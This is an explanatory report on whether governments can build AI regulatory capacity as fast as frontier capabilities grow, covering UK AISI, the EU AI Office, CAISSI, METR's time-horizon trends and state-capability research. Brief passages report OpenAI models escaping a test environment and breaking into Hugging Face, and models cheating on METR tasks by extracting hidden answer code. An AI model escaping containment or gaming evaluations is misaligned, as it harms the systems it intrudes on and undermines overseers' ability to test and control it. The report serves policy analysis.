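# Can regulatory capacity for AI be built as fast as AI capabilities arrive?

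## What regulatory capacity is and who is trying to build it for AI

Since 2023, governments have set up public bodies to oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI), the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and software agents. A handful of companies train these systems, or models, and release stronger ones every few months. A new public body typically needs longer than that to hire its first experts, let alone win its first dispute with a company. The people closest to this work disagree about whether governments can build the ability to oversee AI as fast as AI improves.

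In 2026, Britain publicly debated how to oversee AI companies. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that the most capable models are advancing faster than "our ability to manage the risks". The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had earlier defended the existing system, in which companies volunteer their models for testing, but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The disagreement is partly about speed, but a good deal of it is about what counts as oversight. It is not obvious that a country can oversee AI companies just because it has a strict AI law or a laboratory full of government experts.

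### Capacity and authority

Regulatory capacity is a public body's practical ability to find out what regulated firms do, judge it, and change it. The body gets legal authority to do this on the day a statute takes effect, but its capacity depends on having people who know what to ask for and can tell a good answer from a bad one.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has a good deal of the expertise a regulator needs but no legal authority over AI companies. It tests leading models before release and reports having more than 100 technical staff, but companies can legally refuse to hand over their models. A regulator with legal powers but no experts could order a company to hand over everything, but couldn't tell whether the documents described a safe model or a dangerous one. No AI body lacks expertise to that extent, but when the European Union's AI Office gained the power to demand access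 to models in August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 people, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

Edward Parson, a legal scholar, took the ability to control technological risks apart in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016). He found technical competency, administrative capacity, legal authority and the ability to build political support, in a mixture that varies with the risk. For AI it helps to cut more finely, into six parts:

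- Law is the authority to demand information, set conditions and punish. Without it, firms cooperate for as long as cooperation suits them.
- Staff with technical skill turn information into judgement. A regulator that lacks them ends up accepting the companies' account of their own products.
- Money pays for those staff and for the computing power that tests consume. When it runs short, the experts leave, often for the firms they used to examine.
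- Access means seeing the models themselves, ideally before release, and hearing about accidents. Otherwise regulators learn of trouble from the news.
- Testing methods connect what an expert sees to a conclusion about risk. If they are poor, even people with full access to a model cannot say what it is able to do.
- Political protection lets a body reach unwelcome findings and survive them. Without it, the next government or a well-connected company can stop the work.

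Having plenty of one part of regulatory capacity does not make up for lacking another. A bigger budget, for example, does not give a regulator access to a company. In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Brando Benifei, who had been a rapporteur (a lead negotiator) on the EU's AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), a Chinese account of the Act's enforcement. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act against model developers, so the EU lacked both legal power and access.

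Advocates of strict control and advocates of rules that make room for AI agree, unusually, that agencies should hire technical experts. John Nay and Troy Paredes, who both work for the AI company Norm Ai, are in the second group. In The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Policy and Practice on AI's Frontier*, they urge agencies to hire computer scientists and engineers to work alongside the lawyers. They expect these experts to make regulators more comfortable with the technology, while advocates of strict control expect them to make regulators harder to fool.

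How long it takes to build a regulatory body also depends on the endpoint chosen. A body is set up once it exists and has staff. It reaches first use when it exercises its powers in a real case, and maturity when it does so reliably, including against companies that resist. A body can stall at set-up, with the offices and titles of a working regulator but little of its function. Scholars of state-building call this isomorphic mimicry.

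Even an experienced regulator can start using new powers long before its enforcement matures. The EU's Digital Services Act began to bind the largest online platforms in August 2023, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that none of the early proceedings brought a fine in the first year. He thinks they still mattered, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality changed their minds. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect.

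A testing body without legal powers can reach first use by testing a model that a company voluntarily provides. It seems unlikely to reach full maturity, because it cannot compel a company that refuses.

### The three bodies

The British government founded UK AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The institute has described itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, shows that by September 2026 he held his post in the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The institute's staff test models before and after release, and study how much models help with cyberattacks, how well companies' safeguards hold,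 and whether a model could evade human control. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and count similar bodies in 10 other countries.

They also warn that UK AISI's access to unreleased models is under threat because it depends on the goodwill of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Britain has legal powers over AI, but they are spread among many regulators, and no single body coordinates their work, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It is therefore unclear which official should receive a worrying test result. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches data and AI, called UK AISI's technical capacity world-class but found it cut off from regulatory action, according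 to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute proposed a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the EU AI Office within it in early 2024. The Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the AI Act's term for models that can do many kinds of task and that other firms can build into many products. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to hand over documentation. If the documents are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include source code. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Because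 the Commission does this directly, Christoph expects it to avoid the uneven enforcement that has slowed the EU's data protection law, which authorities in 27 countries apply.

The office first used these powers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect, when it sent model developers formal requests for information (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, had found the office very cooperative until then. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in the autumn the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about safety incidents. Several European campaign groups responded with an open letter that pressed for tougher measures, up to fines and removal from the market. The groups, which are mostly content with the law, also pointed out that the Act's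 most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's measurement agency. The Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute within months of its British counterpart. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and focused it more on the commercial potential of AI, while keeping its testing work, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The Department of Commerce explains that the present name followed a September 2026 order in which President Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"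 throughout the executive branch.

CAISSI has no power to regulate. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and assesses foreign models. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* also lists a task that neither European body has, which is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The AI Office's rules for American developers are an obvious candidate for such regulation, so the two bodies' tasks partly conflict.

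### Why timing is hard

Well before chatbots, lawyers used the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the laws and institutions that govern it. Larry Downes stated it as a law of modern life in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009): "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Adam Thierer quotes this line in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) and adds that government itself has become more dysfunctional and less able to adapt.

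Part of the problem is that a statute reflects what legislators knew when they wrote it. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in animal tests, when people thought carcinogens were rare. Later research suggested that at least half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. The responsible agencies tried to exempt additives with trivial risks, but courts ruled that only Congress could change the rule, and it did not do so until 1996. Legal procedure is also slow. In 2001 a US appeals court ruled on Microsoft business practices that were six years old, a delay the judges said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry".

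These are mostly failures of law. A legislature can reduce them by writing broad duties and leaving the detail to an agency. But the agency then has to keep learning, and the lag is in its staff's knowledge instead of in the law. The EU AI Office is in roughly this position now.

Downes largely welcomed the lag. Thierer complains that critics call for early control but rarely supply a detailed blueprint, though he grants that a few have proposed specific laws or a federal AI agency. He expects societies to adapt and muddle through, as they have before. Car pollution is evidence for this. Parson observes that governments let millions of dirty cars onto the road before they began to clean them up, and that pollution control did catch up. But he counts this pattern as a success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse or suffer irreversible damage in the meantime. The main question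 is probably whether AI will also avoid such harm while regulation catches up. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and no regulator can recall them afterwards.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, governments could still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. The harms become clear only after people have built the technology into products and habits, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and will fight to keep it.

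Genus and Stirling point out that writers who cite the dilemma often neglect Collingridge's advice on living with it. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to avoid relying on one, and to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct.

Parson argues that history contradicts a strict reading of the dilemma, which would make good regulation impossible. Governments have coped well when a new technology did harm in familiar ways, as when a new factory emits known pollutants. They have also coped with nuclear power and aviation, where the risks are hard to calculate. In both industries, competent organisations run a limited number of facilities, engineers build in several layers of safety, and hardly anyone opposes strict control in principle. Governments have had more difficulty with new mechanisms of harm, harms that depend on how people respond to a technology,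 and technologies too loosely defined for a rule to target. Parson puts AI in the last group.

He was writing about AI in general. Frontier developers are easier to regulate because only a few companies can train the most capable models, and similar concentration helped in aviation. But the political agreement is missing, as CAISSI's brief shows.

The three bodies tackle different sides of Collingridge's dilemma. Testing a model before release, as UK AISI does, provides some knowledge while the developer can still easily change course. It reveals what a model can do in a test, but much less about what millions of people will do with it. The AI Office's power to withdraw a model gives it some control after release. But withdrawal becomes more disruptive with each European business that builds on the model, so the office has reason to learn quickly which models should be withdrawn.

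## How fast AI capabilities and their effects arrive

How quickly regulators have to learn depends partly on how quickly AI models improve. The best-known measure of that improvement is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The time horizon has doubled every four to six and a half months, depending on the year the trend is measured from.

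### Measuring the best models

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks as quickly as they can, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, a model with tools for working through a job step by step, tries each task six times, and a program checks the results. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success on a task to the time a person needs. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by the time a person needs, at which it succeeds half the time.

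METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The people METR pays to do the tasks are new to each project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced employee.

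METR (2026) calculated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) among models released since 2023. Growth was even faster in early 2026. In mid-January, when the best model managed about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, Cotra (2026) conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this prediction already looked much too conservative.

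She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the plausible range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long and often has to guess how long they would take a person. It now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Models also cheat, for instance by extracting the hidden code that contains the answer. METR (2026) found in June that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, depended heavily on how its staff treated such attempts.

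The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more trustworthy than the horizons' estimated lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time too, and this possible bias remains untested.

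*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still improving exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but are weaker on tasks that take judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. However, they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this work and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it.

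The gap is also large in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks inside their own companies. Naam used benchmarks to estimate the length of tasks a model can complete with 80 percent success. His estimate was 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. Naam had to convert a different index into task lengths to make the comparison, so the exact multiples are somewhat uncertain. He also had little data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead.

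METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports similar evidence from a small trial. Participants had eight hours to speed up a piece of AI training software, using either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. This 1.8-fold speedup is much smaller than the growth in time horizons would suggest.

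Tasks with checkable results may matter more to regulators than their share of ordinary work implies. Breaking into a computer system is one such task, since an attacker knows whether it worked.

### How well models choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a second measure published in October 2026, showed even faster growth. It tested how well models decide which AI research experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Its eight research problems cover topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test only described experiments and read the reports. A separate coding agent, the same one each time, ran the experiments.

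Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same limits. For each problem, they compared how much computing the model and the best human attempt needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 10 hours when the expert needed 20 has a multiplier of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a plausible range of 1.15 to 4.37. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The recent trend is based on less than a year of releases, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems that give quick, clear feedback.

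They also scored the same runs by the quality of the final result, regardless of how much computing it took. They found that this score has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching results that a human expert could reach, but their best results are improving far more slowly.

### What a doubling time means for a regulator

Suppose a government takes T months to build a regulator, and some measure of AI doubles every d months. By the end of the build, the measure will have grown 2^(T/d) times. With a doubling time of four months, for example, a one-year build leaves room for three doublings, so the measure grows eightfold. The published doubling times give very different answers:

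| Measure | Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency in choosing experiments (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 3.0 months | 16 times | 256 times | about 1 million times |
| Task length, models since 2023 (METR) | 4.3 months | 7 times | 48 times | about 16,000 times |
| Task length, models since 2019 (METR) | 6.5 months | 3.6 times | 13 times | about 600 times |
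| Quality of final research result (Jaffe and Sherburn) | 14.6 months | 1.8 times | 3.1 times | 17 times |

Even the one-year figures are uncertain. The plausible range for the first doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which implies growth of 5 to 133 times in a year. The five-year column mostly shows why extrapolating that far is unreliable. If Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon grew 16,000 times, it would equal nearly a century of one person's full-time work, and METR cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours.

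The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, which may be shrinking. In the autumn METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the change. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If growth in task lengths sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would halve and the growth over any build would be squared, so a sevenfold increase in a year would become nearly fiftyfold.

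The regulator doesn't necessarily need 50 times the staff, or even seven times, partly because the same multiple in task length can mean very different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 METR tasks and found that tasks taking a person two minutes and tasks taking 30 were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

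Regulators' workload depends more on the number of developers, releases and accidents, and on how many businesses build on a model, than on the model's capability. Benchmarks don't measure these numbers. A company that doubles its model's time horizon still has one model for regulators to examine and one set of documents to hand over. Some of the work does increase with capability, because longer tests take people longer to write and check.

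A regulator's work also increases unevenly. Several doublings in capability might not change its advice on, say, attacks on power grids, and then one more could make such attacks feasible for people who could not have carried them out before. The regulator would suddenly need specialists, contacts in the electricity industry and a view on whether to restrict the model. Steady gains on a benchmark give little warning of when that will happen.

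A government that builds regulatory capacity slowly will certainly lack up-to-date knowledge of AI. Cotra described METR's tests as nearly saturated in March, meaning that the best models could already do almost all the tasks. If a government spent two years designing a testing programme around the first year's models, every new model could well pass its tests by the time the programme opened.

### Three clocks

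All of this concerns the frontier, meaning the best models anyone has. Governments also have to track how soon anyone can download a model about as good and how soon people and organisations put AI to use, and each of these happens at its own speed.

Open-weight models, which users can download, trail the frontier by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which is sympathetic to open models, estimated the lag at 4.4 months from METR's data and cited an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. The gap may be wider for hacking and other cybersecurity skills. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight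 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated it at six to seven months.

Mozilla also estimated that the task lengths of open models double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Two fitted lines are weak evidence for that projection, particularly as Mozilla finds that the gap "resets every release cycle", when a new closed model comes out.

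The lag between closed and open models limits how long any control over a closed model can be useful. The EU AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. But if the investigation took six months, people could probably download an open model about as capable by the time the order arrived. The regulator would still have learned from the investigation what to expect from the open model.

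AI spreads through society much more slowly than its capabilities advance. In October 2026 the chief economist of Apollo Global, an American investment firm, wrote that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" and that there were no signs yet of faster productivity growth, according to Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026). Profits are a crude measure of use, since a company can change how it works long before it profits from the change. But the pattern fits *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), in which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet and argued that use trails invention by decades in fields where mistakes endanger people.

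### Does slow adoption give regulators time?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of social change will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. If the effects of AI arrive only as fast as organisations such as hospitals and companies change, a regulator does not have to keep up with every model. It can learn while those organisations work out what to do with the technology.

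Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the risk to patients. They treat this delay as the start of the analysis and ask whether trials could safely go faster. They want serious reform of institutions and don't tell governments to relax. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand AI's harms, the most neglected defence.

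The example also shows that some of the spare time comes from regulation, because regulators require trials that slow adoption. A government that dropped such requirements to adopt AI faster would lose time its regulators could have used to learn.

The argument looks weaker for people who need nobody's permission, such as cyberattackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is roughly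 eight times the spring's daily rate. Observers think many of the cases involved AI, though the count of reports doesn't measure how many.

Criminals don't have to run clinical trials or retrain a workforce before using AI. They seem to have adopted it within months, about as quickly as the open models some of them used became available. Epoch AI estimates that the open models of October had roughly the same hacking skills as the best closed models of the spring.

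Kapoor and colleagues have a good reply, because the British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the ones it had seen. If so, the damage still depended on how well organisations had changed their habits, as Kapoor and colleagues would predict. This also supports their call to build resilience rather than rely on keeping models out of the wrong hands, which they make because they expect capable models to remain widely available.

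Their claim about what sets the pace still holds, but slow organisational change does not always give regulators more time. It gives them years to prepare for harms from AI in diagnosis, which can't occur until hospitals adopt the technology, but less time to prepare for AI-enabled crime, because attackers can have AI while hospitals are still updating their computers.

Different regulatory tasks therefore have different deadlines. Staff who test models before release, read developers' safety documents or investigate accidents inside AI companies need to update their methods every few months, with each new generation of models.

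The time available to prepare for misuse depends on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. When a test finds a dangerous ability in a closed model, governments have perhaps three to seven months to warn the most exposed organisations and get them to fix their weak points. They have less time if criminals can buy illicit access to the closed model, as some did in 2026. Cybersecurity agencies already do much of this preparation, and they need the test results quickly.

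Supervision of AI in medicine, lending, hiring and the courts mostly develops as the technology is adopted, and can take years. Existing regulators can handle much of it because they know the field and can watch the first adopters before others follow. They still depend on people working at the frontier of AI to explain what the next model will be able to do.

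## Why reforms create institutions that look right and do not work

A government in a hurry can pass an AI law and open an office within a year or two, but neither step enables the office's staff to judge a model or make a company change one. Much of what scholars know about this gap comes from poor countries, where donors have spent billions of dollars helping governments set up modern ministries, courts and regulators. Many of these look like their counterparts in rich countries but do much less of the work.

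### One postal rule in 159 countries

Postal services show the gap between how institutions look and how they work unusually clearly, because they are all bound by the same rule. Under the Universal Postal Union's regulations, a post office that can't deliver a foreign letter must send it back within a month, and the country where it was posted pays for its return. Chong, La Porta and colleagues (2014) tested compliance in *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* by sending letters to businesses that did not exist.

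Between December 2010 and February 2011, researchers posted ten letters to each of 159 countries, two to each of the country's five largest cities. They used real cities and postcodes but invented the streets, naming them after Nobel laureates in economics and famous composers. If the streets had been real, a postman might have given a letter to whoever lived at the address, and the researchers couldn't have distinguished that from throwing it away. Each envelope carried a return address in New Hampshire and a request in bold type to send it back. It held only a single sheet of paper, so nobody had much reason to steal it. The researchers then counted returns for a year.

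About 59 percent of the letters came back, and 35 percent did so within three months. El Salvador and the Czech Republic returned all ten within three months. Sixteen countries, including Russia, Egypt, Ghana and Panama, returned none at all. High-income countries returned 85 percent of their letters and low-income countries 32 percent.

Chong and colleagues found that countries which lost letters also tended to do badly on other measures of administration, such as absenteeism among public workers. Poor countries may have better uses for their postal workers than returning a stranger's letter, but that probably doesn't fully explain the losses, because the sender's country pays for the return. Postal staff, equipment and technology explained only about 30 percent of the differences between countries in returning letters. Countries that recruited officials on merit returned more letters, while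 relative public sector pay made no significant difference.

All 159 governments had agreed to the same policy. Nobody could demand a bribe from the sender, and no politician gained from losing the letters. The countries differed in whether the people in their sorting offices did what their governments had promised.

### How form replaces function

*Building State Capability* (Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock, 2017) explains such failures with an idea from the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, who described in 1983 how organisations in the same field come to resemble each other. A funder or government may force an organisation to adopt a structure. Its managers may also adopt one because their profession considers it best practice, or because other organisations have it. An organisation can adopt a structure for any of these reasons without doing its work any better.

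*Capability Traps?* (2010) applied the idea of isomorphic mimicry to states whose reforms create institutions that look right but do not work. The word mimicry comes from biology. The harmless scarlet kingsnake has coloured bands like those of the deadly coral snake, and predators avoid both. A public agency can also survive by resembling one that works. This needn't involve deceit, as the officials may sincerely believe in the reform.

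The people who pay for reform or vote for it need to know fairly soon whether it is working, and a new law or office is visible long before any result. Donors have often made their money conditional on such steps. After the wars in Liberia, Afghanistan and Sudan, for example, international organisations' first demands included laws on competitive bidding for government contracts.

Creating an institution that looks right is also much easier than creating one that works. A few well-educated officials in the capital can draft a law on competitive bidding with help from foreign consultants, but making it work means changing what thousands of other officials do every week, often against the wishes of people who profit from the old ways.

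A private company that copied its rivals' offices but sold bad products would eventually run out of money. A police force or a tax office has no rivals, and its budget comes from politicians and donors. If they are content with new laws, training courses and organisation charts, the agency can survive without doing its job well.

Over time, institutions that focus on appearing reformed learn less about what works. When nobody measures results, a manager who tries something new can't prove that it works better, but colleagues can easily see that it breaks the usual procedure. Andrews and colleagues describe a friend who showed the head of an education ministry a teaching method that had raised children's reading scores. The official replied that his job was to make sure the ministry followed its existing rules, not to improve learning.

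After Mozambique reformed its public finances, only two African countries scored higher on the donors' assessment. But it averaged a B for the laws and systems it had adopted and a C for how officials carried them out. Mozambican officials complained that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed. In the Solomon Islands, donors paid for a modern courthouse after the violence of the early 2000s. The courts used it twice in its first year while a backlog of 800 cases grew (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012, *Looking Like a State*).

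Reformers can also mistake the lack of their preferred solution for the problem itself. Suppose a ministry leaves roads half-built because its budget swings from year to year. A consultant may recommend a medium-term expenditure framework, which plans spending several years ahead. If officials describe the problem as the lack of such a framework, they can call it solved once they adopt one, even if the roads stay unfinished. A government could make the same mistake with AI by deciding that its problem is the lack of an AI safety institute.

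### Asking too much too soon

The second part of the theory, premature load bearing, concerns agencies that have some ability but lose it when they are given too much to do too soon. Engineers can get a steel cable across a gorge by shooting a thread across, then using the thread to pull a string, the string to pull a rope, and the rope to pull the cable. If they hang a heavy load on the string, it breaks and they lose the load too.

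An agency's load depends on the number and difficulty of its tasks and on the pressure each task puts on individual staff. The higher a tax is, the more a trader will pay to avoid it, and the harder it is for a poorly paid inspector to refuse a bribe. Habits, professional pride and attentive managers help staff in an established agency resist, but a new agency has little of any of these. When the pressure becomes too great, its staff stop following the rules, and the agency may end up weaker than before.

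Customs records from Kenya and Pakistan fit this account. The rate that customs collected rose with the official tariff until the tariff reached about 60 percent, then stopped rising.

Andrews and colleagues find something similar in 63 countries by comparing how long a construction permit should take under the law with how long firms said it took. Where it should have taken more than 300 days, firms reported an average of 47. Where it should have taken fewer than 200, they reported 58. They conclude that where rules are too demanding to enforce, officials make deals with individual firms instead. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the survey covered only firms that had received a permit and so missed those that gave up. Countries with very demanding rules may also have had weak administrations to begin with.

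Sparing an agency has drawbacks too. When the United States entered the First World War, the British and French wanted its soldiers immediately, to fill gaps in their own armies. The American commander, General John Pershing, held out for separate American units under American command. Andrews and colleagues say this gave him a capable army, but that many more British and French soldiers died while they waited for it. The politicians who oversee AI regulators face a milder version of this choice. The EU has postponed some of the AI Act's duties, which could be sensible if the officials who will enforce them use the extra time to practise.

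### How the two problems feed each other

When an agency can't do its job, its managers have no results to show, so they point to strategies, training days and new departments. These make the agency look more competent than it is, which encourages politicians and donors to give it more to do. South Sudan's government could do almost nothing when the country became independent in 2011, but one month later it produced a 413-page development plan whose objectives included "zero tolerance" of corruption.

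Pritchett and colleagues explain that the usual responses to failure often leave the problem in place. Governments may adopt a better policy that is just as hard to carry out, or train staff whose main difficulty is pressure rather than ignorance. Donors may run a separate project that succeeds but leaves the ministry unchanged. Governments and donors may also spend more on the same approach because it works in Denmark. Limiting the agency's tasks to what its staff can manage would often help more, but few professionals want to propose something that sounds so unambitious.

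The agency can split in two. A small group deals with foreign funders and knows what they like to read, while the rest of the staff deal with the public and stop paying attention to the reforms. Eventually, changing the official rules no longer affects what anyone does. A state can stay stuck like this for a very long time. Pritchett and colleagues estimate that, at their past rates of progress, the weakest states would need centuries to become as capable as Singapore.

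A well-funded AI regulator in Europe is unlikely to collapse in this way, but a mild version seems possible. Suppose legislators give a new office of 40 people duties covering dozens of models. Checking a developer's tests properly takes weeks, while confirming that the paperwork has arrived takes an afternoon. The staff could meet every legal deadline by confirming paperwork, and the office's annual report would look excellent, but they would have little time left to learn how to check a test.

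### Solving problems instead of copying solutions

Andrews and colleagues call their remedy problem-driven iterative adaptation. They compare building state capacity to travelling from St Louis to the American west coast in 1804, when there was no reliable map and travellers had to find the route as they went. A government in that position should choose a problem that its own people care about and let those who do the work try out solutions, checking the results often and changing the approach until something works. Other agencies can then learn directly from the people who did the work. Rules and structures come last, to make successful habits permanent.

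The EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. A reformer with a ready-made solution would say that the EU lacks an incident database. Under the problem-driven approach, officials would say that they heard too late and look for the quickest way to hear sooner. They might try a phone line to each developer's security team, then run a drill to see whether anyone uses it. They might still end up with a database, but they would know what it had to do.

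Andrews and colleagues support the method with history and their own long experience in developing countries. They are advocating for their own invention, though they admit it is no "silver bullet". A controlled trial would be hard to run because each agency picks its own problem and changes its solution along the way. The method is plausible but still needs independent proof.

A trial in Rajasthan, India, shows that a leader who wants a reform can be unable to get staff to carry it out. Researchers worked with the officer in charge of the police to choose several reforms, then assigned some of the force to try them. For some of the reforms, including changes to duty schedules, those police did exactly the same as the comparison group, even though the officer had authority over them and wanted the experiment.

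Trial and error also requires that an agency can correct its mistakes. A land registry can try again next year, but an AI regulator that misjudges a dangerous open-weight model can't recall the model. The regulator can still do much of its practising in advance, for instance by testing models that are already public and comparing its findings with what users and attackers later discover.

### New York's law on hiring software

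Most of this evidence comes from poor countries, but New York City's attempt to regulate hiring software suggests that rich governments may do no better. In July 2023 the city became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, employers that use automated tools to screen applicants or staff seeking promotion must have an independent auditor audit the tools for bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants that they use the software. The city's consumer and worker protection department can seek fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

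The audits compare how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. In American employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is a conventional warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and relies on publicity to pressure employers and inform applicants. The city's rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

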